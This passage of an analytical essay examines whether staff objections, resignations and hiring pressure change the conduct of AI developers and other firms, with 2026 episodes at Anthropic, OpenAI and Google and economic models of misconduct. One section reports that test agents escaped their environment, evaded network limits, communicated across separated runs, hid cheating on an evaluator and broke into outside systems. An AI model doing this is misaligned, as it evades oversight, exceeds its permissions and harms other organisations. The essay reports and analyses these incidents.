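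Several factors could explain the employees' silence. Many may have accepted the company's argument, and others may have objected internally. Those who cared most about safety had no obviously better frontier developer to join. The timing probably discouraged criticism too. Two days after changing the policy, Anthropic publicly refused the Pentagon's terms, which gave employees who might have criticized the company a reason to defend it.

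Staff silence is also poor evidence that nobody objected. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that September, complained that the company was racing to build superintelligence, which is close to what the dropped commitment was supposed to prevent. His public statement didn't mention the policy, so any link between it and his resignation is a guess.

### The break-in at Hugging Face and the July letter

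In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a UN panel's account of the agents' behavior since May. The agents got around network restrictions, communicated between test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and tried to hide that they had cheated an evaluator. After OpenAI wiped the message board the agents were using, they built another within days of the tests restarting.

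OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorized traffic in May but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July, so for two months even people inside the company had little to object to. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and eventually found four incidents in which its models had broken into the systems of real organizations.

On July 28, 2026, employees of several developers published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that automated AI research could speed up AI progress so much that no one could control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing that progress.

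Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted 1,134 signers on the letter's first day, and the total later passed 1,300. About 87% had signed by the end of the first day, which suggests that the organizers collected most of the names beforehand. Some people may have signed before they heard about the break-in, so the letter may not have been purely a reaction to it.

Even so, 1,300 signers is a lot, equal to about 6% of the researchers and engineers in Zeki's count of ten AI companies, although some signers were executives or worked elsewhere.

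But the letter put little pressure on any employer. The signers included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. They did not threaten to leave or ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said many signers he had talked to did not want a pause, only the option of one in case it became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help*). Gao, whose company had ignored his complaint about the Pentagon contract, signed because he thought no single developer would stop while the others kept racing.

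OpenAI and Anthropic did pause some work. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, writes that both took steps to pause training while they investigated the incidents, partly because of growing concern. But the incidents themselves were a more direct reason. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that when both companies disclosed the incidents, they said they were pausing some evaluations to add monitoring and safeguards. They would probably have done that without a letter, because their agents had just attacked someone else's computers. The pauses were also brief and didn't cover all work. OpenAI told reporters that it had started training a much more powerful model on August 28.

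The government, the letter's actual target, did more. By November, it had taken steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and a White House accord had recommended outside evaluators for the whole industry. The letter may have contributed to these measures, but months of alarming news did too.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon was a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven posts on X. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives." He thought that many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake, and that people at Anthropic understood the danger but believed they had to win the race because nobody else would act responsibly.

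Coxon published his first post at 5:04 p.m. Pacific time on Tuesday, September 8, according to the time X builds into each post's identification number. Associated Press also says Tuesday, and *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) says the evening of September 8, Pacific time. Nolan incorrectly says Monday.

By paddo's count, the thread had 169 million views within five days, 28 times as many as Leike's resignation in 2024, which would have had about 6 million. The thread probably drew more attention because the break-ins that summer made its warning easier to believe. Seniority doesn't explain the difference, since Leike had led a team and Coxon had not.

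Two Anthropic team leaders publicly supported him and stayed. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees were more worried. If he's right, the employees whose departure would hurt Anthropic most are also the most worried, yet few of them leave. Many seem to believe someone less careful would replace them.

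### What the chief executives did next

On September 12, four days after Coxon's posts, Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. He committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators permanent access like that of its own risk staff, and the right to publish their findings (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). He also called for common safety standards among companies in democratic countries and for agreements with authoritarian states. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Altman soon made the same commitment on evaluators for OpenAI. Musk wrote that Amodei was right, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but said the details needed work.

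Coxon may have affected when Amodei made the announcement more than what was in it. Amodei, quoted by paddo, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. But four days is a short time to design a permanent arrangement with outside evaluators, so Anthropic had probably begun work on it earlier. Amodei also gave two other reasons, the growing role of AI in building its successors and the recent incidents. Politicians were discussing urgent regulation too, and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development.

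Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that, Nolan wrote, could approach $2 trillion. At that valuation, a 0.1% drop would have been a loss of $2 billion, as much as losing 100 researchers at $20 million each. There's no evidence that the posts lowered the valuation. But the comparison suggests that a resignation can put more pressure on a developer through publicity than through the lost work, especially just before a share sale.

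Financial pressure also worked against a slowdown. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August. A company with such large commitments needs its revenue to keep growing, which a long slowdown would make harder.

The promise about evaluators has been kept so far. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with them. He also proposed laws that would set speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and said the company had taken first steps toward following such rules voluntarily. Coxon got an important concession on oversight, but not the one he most wanted. Amodei still considered a pause both infeasible and undesirable, whereas Coxon thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

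### Joe Benton and Josh Engels

Coverage of Coxon's departure also included two researchers who had left their jobs before he did. Joe Benton quit Anthropic's safety team in late August to join the evaluation group METR, and Josh Engels left Google DeepMind for METR at about the same time. *一边警告AI失控一边继续训练* (刘, 2026) dates Engels's announcement to September 13, but International Business Times had already covered both moves on September 11 in *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026).

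Engels turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to IT之家's *谷歌研究员离职警告* (2026). He therefore had the bargaining power leading researchers are supposed to have, but he objected to every developer, so he didn't use it to reward a more careful one. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, likewise wrote that the problem was "not about one particular company." He thought competition pushed every developer to spend too little on safety. Employees who leave because they object to all developers don't join a rival developer.

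Their departures may still restrain developers in another way. METR already had access to some of the strongest internal models at several companies, and the September commitments should give outside evaluators more. Former employees who work for these evaluators could publish findings that their old managers can't edit, rather than having to persuade those managers. Benton wanted this. He argued that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing, and that there would be no political will to slow AI down while its progress was hidden inside the companies.

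### What hiring shows

No developer seems to have published the figures that would best show whether these episodes hurt recruiting, such as the share of job offers accepted before and after each one. The available figures are cruder. Zeki estimates that OpenAI has grown rapidly since 2022, so neither the board crisis nor the departures of 2024 stopped it from expanding, though it might have grown faster or hired better people without them. In SignalFire's 2025 figures, OpenAI kept a smaller share of its recent hires than Anthropic did. This is consistent with the events of 2024 having done some damage, but the two companies differ in many other ways.

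Individual moves after the Pentagon deals don't form a clear pattern either. Southern (2026), in *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*, reported that Google lost two researchers in the same week of June 2026. Noam Shazeer, one of the leaders of its Gemini models, went to OpenAI, and the AlphaFold researcher John Jumper went to Anthropic. There's no evidence that Jumper objected to Google's deal, though his move would be consistent with that, and Shazeer joined a company with a similar contract.

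Amodei makes the most direct claim that recruits influence developers. He asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to say so to the companies they turned down. Almost every time a few recruits have done this, he writes, those companies have become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, a handful of candidates could influence employers in a way that hiring statistics would not show. But Amodei benefits from the claim and names no company or practice, so it is worth checking but not yet good evidence.

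### The episodes compared

The dates in this table show how quickly each change followed, not what caused it.

| Episode | What staff did | What the company changed | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board dismisses Altman, November 2023 | More than 700 of about 770 threatened to leave | Reinstated him within five days | Pressure from investors |
| OpenAI's exit agreements, May 2024 | Some refused to sign | Dropped the threat to vested equity six days after the first report | Bad press, legal risk |
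| OpenAI's safety priorities, 2024 | About 14 of 30 safety staff left during the year | Gave independent directors power to delay releases in September | Senators' questions, whistleblower complaint |
| Grok's sexualized images, January 2026 | No known collective protest | Restricted image generation within weeks | National bans, investigations |
| Anthropic drops its pause commitment, February 2026 | No known collective protest | Nothing | None |
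| OpenAI's Pentagon deal, February 2026 | Signed a letter and criticized the deal; Kalinowski resigned after the amendment | Tightened the surveillance terms in three days | Lost users, outside critics |
| Google's Pentagon deal, April 2026 | About 1,000 signed a letter and several resigned | No announced change to the contract | None |
| AI agents' break-ins, July 2026 | More than 1,300 at several companies signed a letter to the US government | OpenAI and Anthropic paused some tests and training | The break-ins themselves |
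| Race to superintelligence, September 2026 | Coxon resigned and two Anthropic team leaders backed him | Anthropic promised evaluators permanent access in four days, and OpenAI followed | Break-ins, political pressure, coming share sales |

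## Whether the pressure changes the firm's conduct or only its workforce

Google kept its Pentagon contract and lost several of the employees who objected to it. Any firm whose conduct drives people away can likewise continue that conduct and accept a different workforce. Of the firm's four main options, only reform ends the misconduct.

| Option | Main cost to the firm | When it tends to be cheapest |
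|---|---|---|
| Reform | The gain from the misconduct | The misconduct earns little, or the people it drives away are hard to replace |
| Pay more | Higher pay for recruits and perhaps for existing staff | Only a few people need the raise |
| Hire people who mind less | Any loss of skill and experience | Many qualified people don't object |
| Make objection costly | Legal risk, and a worse scandal if the public finds out | Employees have a lot to lose and outsiders know little |

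In the earlier example of a firm with 50 jobs to fill, the extra pay came to $250,000 a year with 1,000 qualified people to choose from and $2.5 million with only 100. If the misconduct earns $1 million a year, reform is cheaper than paying extra only in the second case. Even then, the firm could lower its standards instead. If it can find 50 less skilled people who don't object, and each does work worth $15,000 less a year, hiring them costs $750,000 a year, which is still less than reform would cost, so the misconduct continues.

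Some financial firms seem to have relied on people with bad records for years. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) found in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* that 7% of American financial advisers had misconduct records. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but other firms hired some of them, and those firms tended to have worse records. These firms also paid less, although a moral wage premium should have made them pay more. Advisers with misconduct records probably have few other offers, so a firm can hire them without paying extra. Egan and colleagues suggest that such firms survive by serving customers who know little about finance, while firms with cleaner records attract better-informed customers.

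There is less evidence that firms pay employees to tolerate misconduct. *Firm Reputation Following Accounting Frauds* reports that salaries were 5.9% higher in the years when firms committed financial misconduct. Some of the extra pay could be a reward for tolerating the misconduct, but most employees probably didn't know about it, and firms that falsify their accounts often expand quickly, which can also raise pay.

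Deterring employees from objecting also keeps applicants uninformed. Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2022), in *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, studied three state laws that stopped firms from using non-disclosure agreements to silence workers about illegal conduct at work. The laws lowered firms' average ratings by about 5%, and complaints to federal agencies rose. For a firm with 3.5 stars, 5% is about 0.18 stars, roughly as much as ratings fell after the scandals in the 2019 Glassdoor study. The agreements may therefore have hidden about as much bad news at an ordinary firm as a scandal reveals. They also hurt employers that treat people well, because applicants can't easily tell which firms are better.

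### Evidence on what firms do next

No study seems to have followed firms that lost staff over a scandal and checked whether they then broke fewer rules. DesJardine and Briscoe tracked where the employees who left went. According to the Tuck School of Business, DesJardine thinks firms should respond by setting up systems to prevent violations. But nobody has shown that firms follow this advice.

The closest evidence comes from changes in how easily employees can leave. Under a legal doctrine called inevitable disclosure, an American firm can stop a former employee from taking a job at a rival if she could hardly do that job without using the firm's secrets. State courts have disagreed about whether to accept the doctrine. Flammer and Kacperczyk (2019), in *Corporate social responsibility as a defense against knowledge spillovers*, found that firms did significantly more for social responsibility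 after courts in their states rejected it. Employers seem to have tried harder to be admired once their staff could more easily leave for a rival.

But firms can also try to keep employees by looking better than they are. In *Employee turnover likelihood and earnings management*, Gao, Zhang and Zhang (2018) found that firms inflated their profits less in states that accepted the doctrine, which made it harder for employees to leave. This suggests that managers exaggerate profits partly to keep employees from leaving. The risk of losing employees could therefore lead a firm to mislead them about its finances as well as to fund a social program.

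Both studies concern the risk of losing employees for any reason. So does *Corporate social responsibility as an employee governance tool*, which found that firms did more for their employees when states raised unemployment benefits, making job loss less costly. A firm can also raise its social responsibility score without ending the conduct its employees dislike.

In *The Disciplinary Effect of Social Media*, Dube and Zhu (2021) studied how firms react to public complaints from employees by comparing firms before and after their first Glassdoor reviews. Scores for employee relations and diversity improved, mainly at firms that got negative reviews and firms that relied heavily on labor. This is consistent with firms fearing the loss of staff, but managers may also have learned about problems they hadn't known of, or firms with unusually bad first reviews may have improved anyway.

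Reviews may even affect conduct that has little to do with how a firm treats its staff. *Workers' Voices Matter* found that insider trading fell after firms received their first reviews. Few applicants would turn down a job over insider trading, so executives were probably reacting to a sense that more people were watching. The Journalist's Resource, a website that summarizes research for reporters, also cites evidence that publicity about firms that break workplace laws can prevent later violations. Scandals usually bring both publicity and staff losses, so it is hard to tell which one led to a reform.

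Pressure can also push firms from one kind of misconduct to another. *Employee Online Reviews and Corporate Wage Theft* used 3.2 million Glassdoor reviews to study firms that withheld pay or breaks they legally owed. When employees reported this in reviews, the firms did less of it afterward. But firms with more such reports also misreported their finances more. Raghunandan's *Financial misconduct and employee mistreatment* similarly found that firms were more likely to turn to financial misconduct after the authorities caught them withholding wages. Employees notice a short paycheck but rarely see a false entry in the accounts, so firms under pressure to meet profit targets may move to misconduct that their staff are unlikely to notice.

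### When losing researchers would deter an AI developer

Suppose a frontier developer expects a contested project to earn $200 million and to drive away 50 researchers. If each costs $1 million to replace, the departures cost $50 million and the developer still gains $150 million. But if five of the 50 are so hard to replace that losing them delays the next model, at a cost of another $500 million, the total cost rises to $550 million and the developer would do better to drop the project.

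Its leaders can't know in advance whether there will be a delay. If they put the probability at q, they should expect the departures to cost 50 + 500q million dollars, which exceeds $200 million when q is above 30%. They might also underestimate the cost if they judge the decision by the share price. *Employee turnover and firm performance* (2022) found that firms with higher turnover had less predictable financial results, and that investors didn't fully take turnover into account.

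The developer could also try to keep just the five. If each would stay for an extra $20 million, keeping them would cost $100 million and replacing the other 45 would cost $45 million. The total of $145 million is less than the project earns, so the project would go ahead. Dropping it would be cheaper only if the five wanted more than $31 million each. Some might settle for more computing power or a transfer to a project they approve of. So even researchers whom a developer can't replace will deter it only if they refuse everything it is willing to offer.

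A believable threat of 50 resignations before the decision can influence leaders more than 50 actual resignations afterward. Once the 50 have left, canceling the project may not bring them back, so leaders have to consider only who might leave next. If the remaining staff don't mind the project, leaders have little reason to cancel it.

### The dispute over advertising OpenAI jobs

Leaving may only change who does the work, so an employee who objects has to consider whether staying would do more good. Job seekers face the same choice about joining. In July 2024, this choice divided people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. The careers charity 80,000 Hours was advertising OpenAI jobs, and Raemon (2024) argued in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* that it should stop.

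Raemon pointed to the computing power that OpenAI had promised its safety team but not delivered, and to the secret agreements that had kept former employees from criticizing the company. Raemon thought OpenAI should have to earn back free help with recruiting after that record. Raemon considered another pledge or a new safety team too easy to fake, but thought Altman's departure would be a reason to reconsider. Raemon accepted that a few people might do good at OpenAI, but they would need unusual skill and a plan for dealing with the company's leaders, and a job board can't select for that.

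Conor Barnes, who manages the board, had also lost confidence that OpenAI would put safety first. But he said that the board recommended particular jobs and did not endorse the employers. After the news that spring, the board had dropped OpenAI jobs with a looser connection to safety and kept only those in information security and direct safety work, a small share of the company's openings. Barnes argued that even a reckless company would want to stop competitors from getting its models, and that the world was better off if it succeeded. Raemon still wanted the security jobs removed to put pressure on OpenAI, but conceded that keeping them was reasonable.

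They disagreed more about whether an outsider can recognize a real safety job. Raemon thought there was a 60% chance that one alignment job on the board was mostly about making models more capable. Barnes relied largely on OpenAI's description of the team. He said he might stop listing a team's jobs if the team published no relevant safety research for about a year or changed its stated goal to focus less on safety. Those are sensible tests, but under the first, someone could spend a year in the wrong job before the board noticed.

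Several readers thought a listing would look like an endorsement even with a disclaimer, and Barnes reworded the disclaimers. One reader asked who would do good work at OpenAI but need a charity to tell them it was hiring. That point also suggests that removing the listings would hardly have hurt OpenAI, which was already famous. But the narrower list may have steered people who worry about safety toward the safety teams and away from the rest of the company.

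### Who would take the job instead

One commenter objected that OpenAI would fill the jobs anyway, probably with people who cared less about safety. The experiments by Schneider and colleagues give this some support, since honest participants tended to avoid harmful work even when refusing prevented no harm. How much such a replacement matters depends on the job. A careless person in charge of testing for dangerous abilities could miss something important. In a job that mainly makes models more powerful, a careful person may do the same work as a careless one, possibly better.

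Raemon argued that OpenAI is good at choosing capable people, so the person it picks is probably a little better at the job than the runner-up, which makes things slightly worse if the job is harmful. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) makes the same argument and adds that high salaries and fast hiring suggest these companies are short of talent. If so, an extra recruit increases the total work done instead of just displacing someone else.

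Suppose the best candidate would do 100 units of harmful work a year and the runner-up 95. If the best candidate declines and the runner-up starts immediately, the refusal prevents 5 units a year. If the firm takes three months to fill the job, the refusal prevents about 29 units in the first year. Declining prevents more harm when candidates are scarce, which is also when the firm has most reason to offer them high pay.

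An anonymous person quoted by 80,000 Hours thinks one recruit makes almost no difference. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a major AI conference, in 2021, so one more researcher adds only one part in 6,000, while the skills that person gains could later be very useful for safety. But that calculation treats all researchers as equally productive, and companies wouldn't offer some of them $20 million to stay if they were. 80,000 Hours doesn't rule out the argument but is wary of it because people could use it to justify unethical work.

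### How much an insider can change

The case for staying is stronger if an insider can change what the company does. The commenter who raised the objection about replacements thought that even a small chance of improving OpenAI from within could be worth more than almost any other job. Raemon doubted that many people could do it and guessed that the idea was worth discussing for perhaps one effective altruist in 200. OpenAI's leading safety researchers had just left in frustration, and a new recruit would have had less influence than they did.

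*Several promising software engineers have asked me* argues that frontier developers discourage research that doesn't help them build superintelligence. Even safety research can serve that goal, since a test for a dangerous ability can give engineers a score to improve. But 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's 2023 safety policy influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to create similar ones within about a year. If so, the people who wrote it affected three companies while working at one, though they had their leaders' support and Anthropic later weakened the policy.

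The company can also change the employee. Her colleagues mostly believe in what the company is doing, and her unvested shares give her a reason to agree with them. 80,000 Hours therefore says the hope of influencing a company's culture shouldn't be a major reason to join. It advises those who do join to keep friends outside the company and choose carefully which disagreements to raise. It also thinks criticism carries much more weight when it comes from someone who is very good at the job.

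### What a public exit reveals

Applicants and regulators can learn things from a resignation that they couldn't learn otherwise, provided the person is free to speak. Suppose 100 people leave a company, 20 of them because of its conduct. If secret agreements keep 18 of the 20 from speaking, outsiders will hear only two complaints and may think that 2% of leavers objected. Raemon gave this as a reason not to read much into the silence of people who had left OpenAI earlier. Revealing that the agreements exist can be far more informative than making one more complaint, because outsiders then have to reconsider what they assumed about everyone else who left.

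Leaving also ends the employee's access to new information. An employee who expects more serious misconduct might do better to stay, keep records and report it when it happens, but only if she can report safely and would do so. One who has already seen the worst and can explain it publicly loses much less by leaving.

### What the leaver does next

A researcher who quits one frontier developer to do the same work at another mostly shifts the risk from one company to the other. That can still help if the new employer is more careful, but it may also speed up the race between the two. 80,000 Hours suggests places to work on reducing the risks outside frontier developers, such as the UK AI Security Institute, academic groups and nonprofits like METR. Government bodies can't match the companies' pay and find it harder to recruit, so one good researcher may make more difference there.

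Governments and independent evaluators that have to judge a frontier developer may be reluctant to hire its former employees if they still own shares in it. Safety researchers do some of their best work inside the companies, where they have stronger models and more computing power. A researcher has a weaker case for leaving a useful safety job if the alternative is an unrelated job at a bank than if it is an offer from METR.

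### What the charity advises now

80,000 Hours, which last substantially revised its advice in August 2024, recommends avoiding most jobs at frontier developers, including marketing, fundraising and research on more powerful models, unless the applicant trusts the company enough to want it to succeed. But it considers some safety, security and policy jobs among the best available, even at a company that makes the world more dangerous overall. It advises anyone who takes one of these jobs to be financially and psychologically ready to quit.

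The charity prefers companies that acknowledge catastrophic risks, and cites a website that ranked Anthropic's safety practices above its rivals'. It also discloses that a cofounder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president, who owns shares in the company. Applicants therefore have good reason to check the ranking themselves.

According to Barnes, the job board now chooses jobs on the assumption that AI could transform the world within years, and includes some that mainly build skills. Effective altruists also still advertise OpenAI's safety jobs elsewhere. In June 2026, Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* listed one that paid $325,000 a year to identify and forecast catastrophic risks from frontier AI models.
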